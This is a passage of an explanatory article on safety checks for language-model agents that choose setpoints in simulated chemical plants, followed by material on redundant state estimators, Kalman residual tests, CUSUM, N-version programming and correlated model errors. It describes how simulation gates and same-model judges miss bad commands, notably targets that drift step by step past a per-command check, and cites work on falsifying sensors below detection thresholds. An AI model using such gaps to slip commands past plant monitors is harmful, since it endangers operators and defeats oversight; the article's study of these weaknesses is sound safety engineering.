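Two 2026 studies tested simulation checks on setpoints that language models chose for a simulated plant. In *OperAItor*, Javal Vyas and Mehmet Mercangöz of Imperial College London compared five ways of checking a model's commands during equipment failures. In the preprint *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026), the sole author and an independent researcher, used a single simulation check on commands to a distillation column and logged each of its decisions. In both studies, the check used an exact copy of the simulated plant, so its forecasts had no model error.

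### A plant with failing equipment

Vyas and Mercangöz simulated a plant that converts isopropanol to acetone and hydrogen in a heated reactor, then separates the liquids in a ten-tray distillation column. Eight conventional control loops hold the plant's temperatures, pressures and levels. The language model can change a loop's setpoint within a permitted range, change the feed rate, start a standby pump or request an operation such as emergency cooling. When joint monitoring statistics signal a problem, a diagnosis step ranks the likely faults, and the model then proposes a plan of up to three commands.

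The 20 test scenarios combine ten faults, such as a failed pump or a biased pressure sensor. Ten scenarios have one fault, seven have two and three have three. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 end in a plant stop. In those 18, each fault lasts until at least ten minutes after the plant would have stopped, so an agent can't succeed just by waiting. A stop usually means that a protective interlock shut the plant down, so the counts measure how often this last layer of protection had to act, not how many accidents occurred.

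In one scenario, a language model with no validation gave a plausible but wrong command. The reflux drum, which collects condensed vapour from the top of the column, started to leak 100 kmol an hour. The drum normally receives about 153 kmol an hour, returns 80 to the column as reflux and sends out 73 as product, so with the leak its contents would fall by about 27 kmol an hour even if the product flow were shut off. The model lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within the permitted range, and the level loop then withdrew more product to bring the level down. The drum reached its low-level trip 13 minutes after the leak began, compared with 36 minutes without an agent.

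In the same scenario, a check that simulated the plant led to a different plan. The agent reduced the feed and raised the temperature setpoint at the top of the column, which reduced the reflux. The drum kept enough liquid to last until the scheduled end of the leak.

### Five ways to check a plan

Every plan must first pass a basic check that its commands exist and are within range. The five configurations differ in what else they require.

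| Configuration | What a plan needs to pass |
|---|---|
| No validation | Nothing further |
| Language-model judge | Approval from a second call to the same model |
| Digital twin | A 30-minute simulation in which the plant recovers, or failing that, does better than with no action |
| Rules only | A complete record with valid evidence, a relevant hazard, and the right authority and procedure |
| Rules and simulation | All of the rules, plus a 30-minute simulation that crosses no limit and loses little safety margin |

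The model gets up to four attempts at each decision and receives the reason for each rejection. An earlier system from the same group, *From Detection to Action* (2026), used a similar loop, with a separate agent that turned each violation into a correction for the next prompt. If no plan passes, the judge and both rule-based configurations send nothing, but the digital twin can still send the best plan it has simulated.

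The rules come from a framework that *ADMITBench* (Misra, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) describes as a series of gates. A plan that fails one gate can't make up for it with high scores on the others. Fixed rules decide the verdict, so the same record always gets the same result. Misra and colleagues stress that this makes the verdict repeatable but not necessarily correct. People write the rules, and a missing procedure or a wrong limit gives a misleading verdict.

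In *OperAItor*, the model has to cite entries from a trusted log of measurements and alarms as evidence, and its own diagnosis doesn't count. To change a setpoint, it must also confirm that the loop is in automatic and that someone has verified the measurement. These rules don't involve predicting what a command will do, so a well-documented plan to lower the level in a leaking drum could pass them.

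Vyas and Mercangöz ran every combination of model, configuration and scenario once, 500 runs in all. In the first protocol, the agent could make a new decision every five minutes while a fault lasted. In the second, it made one decision per fault episode and another only after a new high-priority alarm or pump failure. The table gives the number of plant stops in 20 scenarios.

| Model and protocol | No validation | Judge | Digital twin | Rules only | Rules and simulation |
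|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano, first protocol | 9 | 11 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-5 nano, second protocol | 7 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B, second protocol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 8 | 7 |
| Mistral 7B, second protocol | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, second protocol | 13 | 15 | 12 | 7 | 9 |

In the second protocol, there were 18 stops when no agent intervened. The three larger models each had 7 stops without validation and 5 to 8 with it, so most of the improvement came from the agents. Across the 12 combinations of these models with a validator, the count stayed at 7 in nine, fell in two and rose in one.

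The count may stay near 7 because seven scenarios were very hard for every configuration. Four involve a loss of condenser cooling, and three a leaking reflux drum. In a separate analysis of the four cooling cases, Vyas and Mercangöz found no single permitted action that kept the plant within its limits. A validator can't keep the plant within its limits if none of the plans it receives would work, so these scenarios are of little use for measuring how good a validator is.

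Validation made more difference in the first protocol, where either the digital twin or the rules cut the number of plant stops from 9 to 5. The agent makes more decisions in that protocol, so it has more chances to do harm. In one scenario, the reactor's hydrogen vent slowly lost capacity, which would have stopped the plant after 178 minutes without an agent. The unvalidated agent got past that point by repeatedly cutting the feed and changing the pressure setpoint. These changes upset the balance between the reactor and the column, and the reflux drum ran low at about 237 minutes, after the vent had been restored. The plan the digital twin selected kept the plant running. The two protocols also differ in how they diagnose faults and explain rejections, so the number of decisions may not be the only reason validation helped more in the first.

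### A language model as judge

The judge receives the proposed commands, the plant's current state, the diagnosis and a set of written criteria. Without simulating the plant, it decides whether the plan addresses the likely fault, moves the plant in the right direction and is proportionate. In the vent scenario above, the agent with a judge made the same kind of changes as the unvalidated agent, and the plant stopped at about 246 minutes.

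One explanation is that the same model proposes and judges the plans, so a misunderstanding that produces a bad plan can also lead the model to approve it. Similarly, running a network on two computers doesn't expose learned errors, because both copies share them. Vyas and Mercangöz note that the errors may be correlated, but they did not test a judge from a different model family.

A judge can also cause harm by rejecting good plans. In this benchmark, doing nothing leads to a stop in 18 of 20 scenarios, so wrongly rejecting a pump start can be as harmful as wrongly accepting a setpoint. Vyas and Mercangöz saw both wrongful rejections and wrongful acceptances with GPT-5 nano in the first protocol.

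The evidence against the judge is weaker than the Llama result suggests. Stops rose from 13 to 15 for Llama and from 9 to 11 for GPT-5 nano in the first protocol, fell from 7 to 6 for GPT-5 nano in the second, and didn't change for the other two models. Each comparison used one run per scenario, so repeated runs could easily reverse a difference of one or two stops. But nothing in these results suggests that a judge works as well as the rules for the model that most needed help.

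### Why the rules helped the smallest model

Llama 3.2 3B went from 13 stops to 7 with the rules, by far the largest improvement in the second protocol. In four scenarios, a single pump failed and the plant had a working standby. The model did nothing without the rules, but with them it started the standby pump within 2.5 minutes. This suggests that the improvement came from something other than blocking bad commands.

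A check that only blocks commands can't turn inaction into a pump start, so the change probably came from the other parts of this configuration: a request for a structured record, feedback on what is missing, and a planning step by a language model. These four scenarios would account for most of the six stops avoided. Vyas and Mercangöz accordingly credit the whole configuration rather than the rules alone.

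The digital twin helped this model very little, with 12 stops. It can choose only among the plans the model proposes, so it can't help if none of them is useful. Adding simulation to the rules gave 9 stops, two more than the rules alone, possibly because this combination rejects any plan whose forecast crosses a limit, even if doing nothing would cross it sooner. The digital twin compares the two outcomes and picks whichever stops later.

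In an offline test, Vyas and Mercangöz also submitted 20 deliberately inadmissible proposals, one for each scenario. The rules blocked 12 of them. Four of the 12 were attempts to bypass a protective function, six were requests for emergency cooling or a pressure release without the required evidence, and two skipped steps in a procedure. Such a test covers only the violations its designers thought of.

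### Decisions that take longer than the plant allows

The simulation paused the plant's clock while the models and validators worked, which matters for the fastest faults. When the reflux pump fails and nobody intervenes, the column trips after 6.9 minutes. In a separate test, the monitoring statistics took 2 minutes to confirm this fault, leaving about 5 minutes to respond. Mistral with the digital twin averaged 6.75 minutes per decision on the researchers' hardware, so on a running plant the standby pump would have started too late.

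GPT-5 nano was faster, taking about 2 minutes with the digital twin and 28 seconds with the rules alone. With the digital twin, simulating the plant took about 80 percent of its decision time, so a faster language model would not remove most of the delay.

### A gate over distillation targets

Rosenthal simulated a standard 40-stage distillation column that separates two components. The specification requires the lighter component to make up 0.99 of the top product and 0.01 of the bottom product. Every five minutes, the language model DeepSeek-V4-Flash proposes a target for each product, and a predictive controller adjusts the reflux and boil-up to reach the targets. Limits always apply to the targets' size, order and rate of change.

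For each proposal, the gate copies the column's state and simulates 30 minutes with the new targets, assuming the feed does not change. It tests nine constraints, including product purity, liquid levels and valve limits. If the simulated column violates any of them, the gate sends the last targets it accepted. If it has not accepted any yet, the run ends.

The gate ran at four operating points, each with five scenarios and ten repetitions. Four scenarios changed the feed's flow or composition, and the fifth had no disturbance. Each run covered an hour, or 12 proposals. The gate checked 1,839 proposals and blocked 590, almost a third.

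### Targets that pass one at a time

The most serious failure occurred at two operating points with high feed flow, after a further 20 percent rise in the feed pushed the products away from specification. Without the gate, the language model set new targets close to the disturbed compositions in 6 of 10 runs at one point and 5 of 10 at the other. The controller followed these targets, and the products drifted further. In one run, the bottom product moved toward a lighter-component fraction of 0.69 instead of 0.01.

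The numbers in the following sequence are invented, except the specification of 0.01 and the gate's limit of 0.03 for the bottom product. The sequence assumes that the column settles at whatever target it receives.

| Proposal | Proposed target | Margin to the limit | Gate's verdict | Target sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.014 | 0.016 | Accept | 0.014 |
| 2 | 0.019 | 0.011 | Accept | 0.019 |
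| 3 | 0.025 | 0.005 | Accept | 0.025 |
| 4 | 0.032 | −0.002 | Block | 0.025 |

The first three proposals pass because the gate simulates each as if it were the last. Over 30 minutes at a fixed target of 0.014, the column is stable and all nine margins are positive. The danger comes from the targets the model will choose next, which the forecast does not include. The three valve closures on the cooled tank posed the same problem.

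A longer forecast with the same fixed target would not reveal the drift. In Rosenthal's runs, every time the gate blocked a command during this failure, it did so because of a violation in the first five simulated minutes, so the remaining 25 minutes of the forecast gave no earlier warning. The gate could instead simulate the language model's future choices, but that would take about six more model calls per proposal.

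In the table, the last accepted target is 0.025, two and a half times the specification, because the gate had already accepted the earlier steps. Each time the gate blocks a proposal, it falls back to 0.025, which keeps the drift from getting worse but can't bring the column back to specification.

Rosenthal measured error as the deviation from specification added up over the hour, in mole-fraction minutes. At the first operating point, the worst-case error fell from 11.46 to 0.774 with the gate, equivalent to the average deviation falling from about 0.19 to 0.013 mole fraction.

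| Operating point | Measure | No gate | With gate | No gate, clearer prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Median | 6.40 | 0.486 | 0.126 |
| First | Worst case | 11.46 | 0.774 | 0.126 |
| Second | Median | 2.41 | 0.514 | 0.100 |
| Second | Worst case | 9.48 | 0.604 | 0.100 |

No run that Rosenthal examined, with or without the gate, returned to within 0.001 of the specification during the hour. In an earlier set of runs, 7 of the 48 commands the gate blocked were the model's attempts to return, which it blocked because the simulation predicted an impossible negative flow. This didn't happen in the repeat runs, so it depends on the particular trajectory, but it suggests that a fallback can't always jump straight back to the specification and may have to return in stages.

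A clearer prompt worked better than the gate, as the last column of the table shows. The original prompt did not make clear that the error to minimise was the distance from the fixed specification. When Rosenthal added one instruction saying so, no run followed the drifting column, and errors were about a quarter or less of those with the gate. However, Rosenthal tested the new prompt on only one model. Engineers can also write such an instruction only after they have seen the failure, whereas the gate limited the damage without anyone knowing the cause.

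### Most blocks had little to do with danger

The gate's upper limit on the purity of the top product caused 534 of the 590 blocks. This limit is 0.99, the same as the product's specification. After a feed disturbance, the predictive controller settles at a purity between 0.00004 and 0.0006 above 0.99. The gate tolerates a violation of only 0.000001, so it rejects nearly every proposal. A very slightly over-pure product is not a hazard, so enforcing the limit this precisely serves no safety purpose.

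Rosenthal sorts all the blocks by their effect:

- 318 replaced a target that was off specification.
- 221 rejected the specification and then sent the specification anyway.
- 51 ended the run because the gate had no accepted target to fall back on.

The 318 corrections look like good work, but only 56 blocks had any cause other than the purity limit. At least 262 of the corrections therefore came from the same limit that rejected the specification itself. That limit blocked good and bad targets alike, so the gate wasn't distinguishing between them in these cases.

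The corrections still improved control. At normal feed conditions, the gate blocked 11 of 12 proposals in every run of three scenarios, and the column ran on the specification for the rest of the hour. When the feed flow fell by 20 percent, the median error was 0.061 with the gate and 0.198 without it. The gate helped mainly by blocking the language model's commands. This fits another result from the study, in which an ordinary predictive controller handled feed disturbances about ten times better than the ungated model, but the model was better at moving the column toward its specification from unusual starting conditions.

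The 51 ended runs are the most awkward result. Fifty of them were at one operating point with low feed flow, where the model behaved well and proposed the specification at the start. The simulated purity passed the limit by 0.0005 within six seconds, and the gate had nothing to send instead. The gate made this operating point unusable, while the two points with drifting targets kept running. Rosenthal's first suggested repair is to set the target slightly inside the limit. A target of 0.989, for example, would leave a margin larger than the largest offset in the data, but nobody has yet rerun the experiment with such a margin.

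The preprint also reports that the gate intercepted 100 percent of unsafe proposals. The gate's own simulation defines which proposals are unsafe, so the figure shows only that the log is consistent. Rosenthal says this and notes that the count excludes the early drifting targets.

### How far the results carry

Neither study tested a check whose model was wrong. In the cooled-tank example, a 3 percent error in heat transfer was enough to make the gate accept a runaway. Rosenthal's purity limit is even more sensitive, because an error of 0.001 in the forecast would change most of the verdicts. On a real plant, a check could reject commands more or less often, and some rejections would be wrong in ways these experiments can't show.

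The language models in *OperAItor* were small, and a stronger model might make fewer mistakes, but a side experiment gives some reason for caution. Vyas and Mercangöz gave GPT-5 nano and the larger GPT-5 mini more information, including an operating manual, for six scenarios that had gone badly. Neither improved consistently, and in several trials both kept commanding more reflux while the drum was emptying. Rosenthal repeated the comparison without the gate on a second model, NVIDIA's Nemotron-3-Super. It also handled disturbances worse than the predictive controller, but by a factor of about 2 instead of 10.

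Both systems choose setpoints, unlike neural controllers that move valves. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), LLM agents of this kind adjust a few setpoints above the PID loops and leave the loops alone. They are meant for broad trade-offs, such as reducing throughput instead of demanding more cooling. When a neural controller sends a bad valve command, there is no PID loop below it to absorb disturbances.

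A network that moves a valve every few seconds would also leave far less time for the check. The slowest checks in these experiments took minutes, and the unstable reactor described earlier has to be corrected within about 40 seconds. A simpler plant model could run much faster, but its forecasts would contain the model errors that both studies avoided.

A language model can read why a check rejected its plan and propose another, and much of Llama's improvement probably depended on that. An ordinary policy network can't use such an explanation, so given the same measurements it repeats the same command unless it is trained further, as the network in Bo and colleagues' reactor study was. A gate over a policy network therefore relies more on its fallback, the part that performed worst in Rosenthal's experiment.

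The failure with drifting targets doesn't depend on language, so it is likely to occur with neural process controllers too. Any controller that sends a new command every few seconds or minutes can move a plant step by step toward a limit, and a gate that simulates each command alone will accept the early steps. A valve network's steps are smaller and more numerous, so each looks even more harmless.

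Both gates also started their forecasts from the exact state of the simulated plant, including the compositions and liquid amounts inside the column. Operators of a real plant can measure only part of that state.

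## Checking the plant's state with redundant estimators

A controller needs the correct plant state to choose the right command. On a real plant, that state comes partly from instruments and partly from inference, and either can be wrong. If the cooled tank's thermometer reads low, the network, the simulation gate and the high alarm all use the wrong temperature. A redundant estimator calculates the same quantity from other instruments or a model, so the control system can compare the two values.

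Redundant estimators check the information behind a command, so they can miss a wrong command based on accurate information. Suppose the thermometer is accurate, but a network with an inverted gain closes the cooling valve when it should open it. An estimator that receives the valve position predicts that the tank will warm, and its predictions match the thermometer even as the temperature runs away. Catching this error requires simulating the command's consequences.

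### Predict, compare, correct

An observer is a state estimator that repeats a cycle of three steps. For the storage tank with a cross-section of 10 m², for example, the observer could run one cycle a minute, starting from an estimated level of 2.000 m.

1. Predict. The meters show 100 m³/h entering and 98 m³/h leaving, so in a minute the level should rise by 0.003 m, to 2.003 m.
2. Compare. The level sensor reads 2.023 m. The residual, the measured value minus the predicted one, is 0.020 m.
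3. Correct. The observer moves its estimate part of the way toward the sensor. With a correction factor of 0.5, the new estimate is 2.013 m.

For a plant with many variables, *Grounds for Suspicion* (2021), a paper on detecting attacks on industrial control systems, combines the steps in one equation:

$$\hat{x}(k) = A\hat{x}(k-1) + Bu(k-1) + L\,\big(y(k-1) - C\hat{x}(k-1)\big)$$

Here x̂ is the estimated state, u the commands and y the readings. The matrices A and B describe how the old state and the commands produce the new state, and C gives the readings a state should produce. L holds the correction factors. In a Kalman filter, the most common observer, L depends on the expected noise in the sensors and the process, so a noisier sensor gets a smaller correction.

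L also lets a measured variable correct the estimate of an unmeasured one. If the cooled tank is 1 °C cooler than predicted, 10,000 kJ of expected heat is missing, and the filter can raise its estimate of the unreacted material. But a thermometer that has started to read 1 °C low gives the same residual, and the filter attributes it to whatever cause its designer built into the model.

A residual is never exactly zero, so the check needs a threshold. *Grounds for Suspicion* combines all the residuals into one number, z = r<sup>T</sup>Σ<sup>−1</sup>r, where Σ describes how much they normally vary. It has the same form as Hotelling's T², applied to residuals instead of readings. The engineer sets the threshold to give an acceptable rate of false alarms. If the tank's residual normally has a standard deviation of 1 cm, a threshold of 3 cm gives about four false alarms a day at one reading a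 minute.

Such a check can expose a fault that the simulation gate missed, the stuck supply valve that made the coolant 2 °C too warm. An observer running alongside the gate would show the tank about 0.6 °C hotter than predicted after the first minute, and hotter than predicted every minute after that. The 90 °C alarm would sound only after about 24 minutes.

### A drift that stays hidden

Suppose the storage tank's level sensor starts to drift low by 0.14 m an hour while 100 m³/h flows in. The level controller keeps the reading steady by cutting the outflow to 98.6 m³/h, so the real level climbs by 0.14 m an hour. With 1 m of free height, the tank overflows after about seven hours.

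The flow meters show the imbalance. Every minute the filter predicts a rise of 0.23 cm, and every minute the sensor shows none. But the filter then corrects its estimate toward the sensor, which removes part of the discrepancy before the next one arrives. The residual grows only until each correction cancels each new discrepancy. If d is the drift per cycle, it settles at

$$|r| = \frac{d}{L} = \frac{0.23}{0.5} \approx 0.47 \text{ cm}$$

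When the tank overflows, the estimated level is almost a metre wrong, but the average residual is still half a centimetre, far below the 3 cm threshold. The residual stays small because the filter has adjusted its estimate to fit the faulty sensor reading.

| Correction factor | Residual under this drift |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | Settles at 0.47 cm |
| 0.1 | Settles at 2.3 cm |
| 0.05 | Settles at 4.7 cm |
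| 0 | Grows by 14 cm an hour |

A factor of 0.05 would bring the drift above the threshold. But the estimate would then depend more on the flow meters, and a meter error could push it the same few centimetres from the true level. With a factor of zero, the filter ignores the level sensor and only adds up flows, so any constant meter error accumulates without limit.

A running sum, or CUSUM, is a better way to detect a small residual that persists. In the form given in the documentation of JMP, a statistics program, it adds each deviation, subtracts a fixed allowance k and never falls below zero. For a sensor that reads too low, with q as the amount by which the reading falls short of the prediction:

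$$S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + q_t - k)$$

Random noise averages zero, so subtracting the allowance keeps bringing the sum back down. With an allowance of 0.25 cm, about half the residual to be detected, the drift adds 0.22 cm a minute to the sum. If the alarm limit is 15 cm, the sum reaches it after about 70 minutes, when the real level has risen by only 16 cm.

This works against noise but not against a constant error in a flow meter. Suppose each meter is good to 1 percent of 100 m³/h, or 1 m³/h. If the two errors are independent, they typically combine to

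$$\sqrt{1^2 + 1^2} \approx 1.4 \text{ m}^3/\text{h}$$

In a 10 m² tank, that is 0.14 m an hour. A healthy tank with such meter errors therefore gives the same 0.47 cm residual as the drifting sensor, and the running sum triggers an alarm in both cases. To prevent the false alarm, the engineer has to raise the allowance to at least 0.47 cm, but then the sum no longer builds up when the sensor drifts. If both meters are wrong by the full 1 m³/h in opposite directions, a drift of up to 0.2 m an hour can go undetected, and at that rate the tank overflows in five hours.

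Meters accurate to 0.2 percent would reduce the hidden drift to about 0.03 m an hour and extend the seven hours to about 35. A second level instrument would help more, because it limits how large a hidden error can get, while the flow balance limits only how fast the error grows. If the second instrument is accurate to 5 cm, it will disagree with the drifting sensor by more than that after about 20 minutes.

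The worst error a detector can miss is easiest to study by assuming that an attacker causes it. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) tunes a running sum on Kalman filter residuals to a chosen false alarm rate, then calculates how much an attacker could affect the plant by falsifying a sensor without setting off the alarm. It does the same for the z test and compares the two. Its predictions of the detector's performance were accurate in simulations of a linearised chemical reactor. As long as the model is right, the calculation gives an upper bound on the effect of undetected faults in the sensors it covers, which accidental drift will rarely reach.

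### Estimators learned from plant records

An estimator can also use historical plant data instead of equations. Hines, Garvey and colleagues evaluated such methods for the NRC as a way to detect instrument drift in nuclear plants between calibrations. An algorithm uses the data to predict what each instrument should read now, and a deviation from the actual reading reveals a fault. One such algorithm, an auto-associative neural network, takes in all the readings and outputs an estimate of each.

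The network can have a weakness similar to that of the tank's filter. The drifting reading is one of the network's inputs, so the estimate may partly follow the drift. If an instrument was already reading low when the plant made the training records, the network learns the false value as normal.

A simpler check for a plant that already runs on neural networks is to train several and compare their outputs. The European Patent Office's *Method for detecting a faulty prediction in a neural process control* (2000) describes a patented version of this check, first filed in Germany on 16 August 1995. Five neural process models each receive signals from four sensors. A common stage combines their outputs for the regulator that controls the process and calculates how far they spread around their average. If the spread exceeds a set limit, an alarm sounds.

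Suppose the five models predict the cooled tank's temperature ten minutes ahead as 79, 80, 81, 82 and 83 °C. The standard deviation is 1.4 °C, which is within a limit of 3 °C, so the prediction is accepted. At an operating point that the records don't cover, they might predict 76, 82, 88, 95 and 101 °C. The standard deviation is then 8.9 °C, which triggers the alarm. The method should work best at points like this, because networks with different random starting weights tend to make different predictions where there is a gap in the data.

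Comparing several networks does not help when the records they were trained on are misleading. In the earlier reactor example, the records showed a gain of +0.5 K per percent of valve opening, when the true gain was −2 K. Five networks trained on those records might learn gains of 0.48, 0.49, 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52. For a 4 percent closure, they would predict cooling of 1.92 to 2.08 K, with a standard deviation of 0.06 K. The reactor would warm by 8 K, so the predictions would be wrong by 10 K, about 180 times their standard deviation.

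Most cases lie between these two. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) defines a model's error as the true value minus the predicted one, and measures how similar two models are by the correlation ρ between their errors. Suppose N models have errors of the same typical size σ, centred on zero, and every pair has the same correlation. Then

$$\text{typical spread} = \sigma\sqrt{1-\rho} \qquad\quad \text{error of the average} = \sigma\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}}$$

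For five models, each typically wrong by 5 K, this gives:

| Correlation between errors | Typical spread | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 K | 2.2 K |
| 0.5 | 3.5 K | 3.9 K |
| 0.9 | 1.6 K | 4.8 K |

As the correlation between the five models' errors rises, their estimates move closer together and the error of their average grows. The models therefore look most reliable when averaging reduces the error least. Adding models doesn't solve this, because at a correlation of 0.9 the error of the average stays above 4.7 K however many there are.

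### Programs that failed together

Software engineers met the same problem with N-version programming, in which separate teams write a program to the same specification and a voter takes the majority answer. Some systems compared the programs' outputs without voting. On the Airbus A310, two programs ran the slats and flaps, and a lasting difference between their outputs disconnected the system. Engineers expected this redundancy to improve reliability because they assumed that independently written programs fail independently.

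Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986) tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million random cases and compared the answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

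Six of the versions never failed, and each of the others gave the right answer in more than 99 percent of cases. At these failure rates, two or more versions would have failed on the same case about 126 times if their failures had been independent. This happened 1,255 times, and in two of those cases eight versions failed at once.

About half of the 45 faults involved two or more programs, and the shared faults that had been analysed occurred in programs from both universities. One of these faults was in the code that determines whether three points lie on a straight line. One way to do this is to check whether the angle at one of the points is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. Their code differed, so one version failed 231 times and another 37, but the first failed every time the second did.

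Knight and Leveson suggest that shared faults may be the ones that survive debugging, because compilers and tests catch the others. Similarly, testing on held-back records removes neural networks with errors of their own but keeps those that share the records' false gain.

The experiment covered one small program, and Knight and Leveson warn that the result may not extend to others. They claim only that N-version programming may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, not that it never works. The result still caused a dispute, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* they accuse some of the method's supporters of making inaccurate statements about their work.

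Language models show a similar pattern. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 349 models on one set of multiple-choice results and 71 on another. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time in the larger set and 60 percent in the smaller, at least about double the rate expected by chance. Agreement was higher between models from the same company and between more accurate models.

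*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of the questions, worse than the best single model at 90.5 percent. At least one model was right on 98.4 percent, so on about 14 percent of the questions the vote failed even though a model had given the correct answer. These percentages come from exam-style questions, so they don't carry over to process networks. The networks in a plant would probably have even more in common, since they usually learn from one plant's records, while language models learn from large and partly different collections of text.

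### Checking forecasts on a simulated nuclear reactor

The Nearly Autonomous Management and Control (NAMAC) project implemented such a comparison for a nuclear reactor. *Development and Assessment of a Nearly Autonomous Management and Control System* (Lin, Athe and colleagues, 2020) describes neural networks that advised operators of a simulated Experimental Breeder Reactor II, a sodium-cooled reactor, when one of its two main pumps lost speed. The advice was reasonable in the situations covered by the training data, in which the pump lost 50 percent of its speed. Decision errors grew when the loss was much larger or smaller.

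Lin, Athe and colleagues (2021), in *Digital-Twin-Based Improvements to Diagnosis, Prognosis, Strategy Assessment, and Discrepancy Checking*, therefore added a check on whether the reactor responds as predicted:

1. One network infers the peak fuel temperature, which is difficult to measure directly, from three sodium temperatures.
2. A second network forecasts fuel temperature and core power for each available way of speeding up the healthy pump.
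3. The system recommends the option with the best score for temperature, power and pump wear.
4. At 100 and 200 seconds, the discrepancy checker compares the forecast power with the measured power, and the forecast fuel temperature with the value that the first network now infers.
5. If either differs by 10 percent or more of its starting value, the checker sends the command to shut the reactor down.

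In the main demonstration, the power differed by 0.60 and 0.88 percent at the two checks, and the fuel temperature by less than 0.5 percent, so the reactor kept running. Lin and colleagues then simulated 46 pump failures of different sizes and speeds. The difference exceeded 10 percent in three of them, all with a complete loss of torque at the fastest rate tested. The forecasts were also worst under these conditions, so the checker responded in the right cases.

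The 10 percent limit was chosen only for the demonstration, and it is too loose for fuel temperature. The normal peak is about 606 °C and the operating limit is 685 °C, so a forecast can be wrong by 60 °C, three-quarters of the margin, without triggering a shutdown. In the training database, fuel temperature always stayed between 92 and 107 percent of normal, so a forecast of no change would have passed for every pump failure. Power varied much more, from 60 to 110 percent, so the power comparison probably detected most of the bad forecasts.

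The power comparison is also more independent, because one of its two values comes from a sensor. Both values in the fuel temperature comparison come from neural networks trained on data from a single simulator, GOTHIC, which also stood in for the reactor in the tests. If GOTHIC misrepresents how heat leaves the fuel, both networks learn the same error and the simulated reactor has it too, so the estimates and the simulated reactor still agree. GOTHIC's developers had compared it with real loss-of-flow tests on the reactor, which makes a large error of this kind less likely, but the NAMAC experiment could not have detected one.

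Another result from the same study suggests a better comparison. Lin and colleagues trained two types of network to infer fuel temperature. Feedforward networks use only the present readings, while recurrent networks also use recent ones. When they added random noise of 0.1 percent, about 0.4 °C, to the sodium temperature above the core, the recurrent network's mean squared error on the training data rose from 1.9 to 193, so its typical error grew about tenfold. The feedforward network's mean squared error rose only from 2.6 to 3.1. With noise on either of the other two thermometers, the feedforward network did worse.

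Lin and colleagues kept only the recurrent network, which handled unfamiliar pump failures much better than the other network. If they had run both, noise on any of the three thermometers would probably have made the two networks' estimates differ. Running two types of network can therefore expose some sensor faults, even when both are trained on the same data. It would not expose a false relation in that data, because both networks would learn it.

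### What has to differ

Two estimates are independent with respect to a fault if that fault can't bias both in the same direction. The same pair can therefore be independent for a drifting sensor but not for a false gain.

| Second source | What it can expose | What it still misses |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the network on another computer | Random computer faults | Every learned error |
| Networks with other starting weights, same records | Guesswork in gaps between the records | A false gain or a biased sensor in the records |
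| A network trained on deliberate valve tests | A false gain in the old records | A false reading from a shared sensor |
| A first-principles model using the same instruments | A false gain, or readings that break a balance | Errors in the model's assumptions, and drifts smaller than the meter errors |
| An instrument that works on a different principle | Drift or failure of the original instrument | A wrong command calculated from true readings |

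The best protection against false readings is a separate sensor that works on a different principle. At Texas City, a second displacer of the same type, uncalibrated in the same way, would have given the same falling reading.

A physical model is independent of the false correlations in plant records only if its constants come from another source. If an engineer fits the jacket's heat transfer coefficient to the records that trained the network, some of the errors in those records carry over into the check. The model's structure still helps, because no positive coefficient can make colder coolant heat the tank.

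A second network trained on another year of records under the same controller will agree with the first, so their agreement doesn't show that either is right. For an independent check, the second network's training data must include periods when someone moved the valve for reasons unrelated to the tank's temperature, as the engineers at the metal caster did.

Engineers can't show by testing alone that two estimators fail independently. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that for systems that must almost never fail, no feasible experiment can justify the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Likewise, observing directly that two estimators are wrong together less than once in a million hours would take at least a million hours of operation, about 114 years on one plant. To argue for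 independence, engineers instead have to trace whether each fault that could make one estimate wrong, such as a blocked pressure connection or a bias in the training records, also affects the other.
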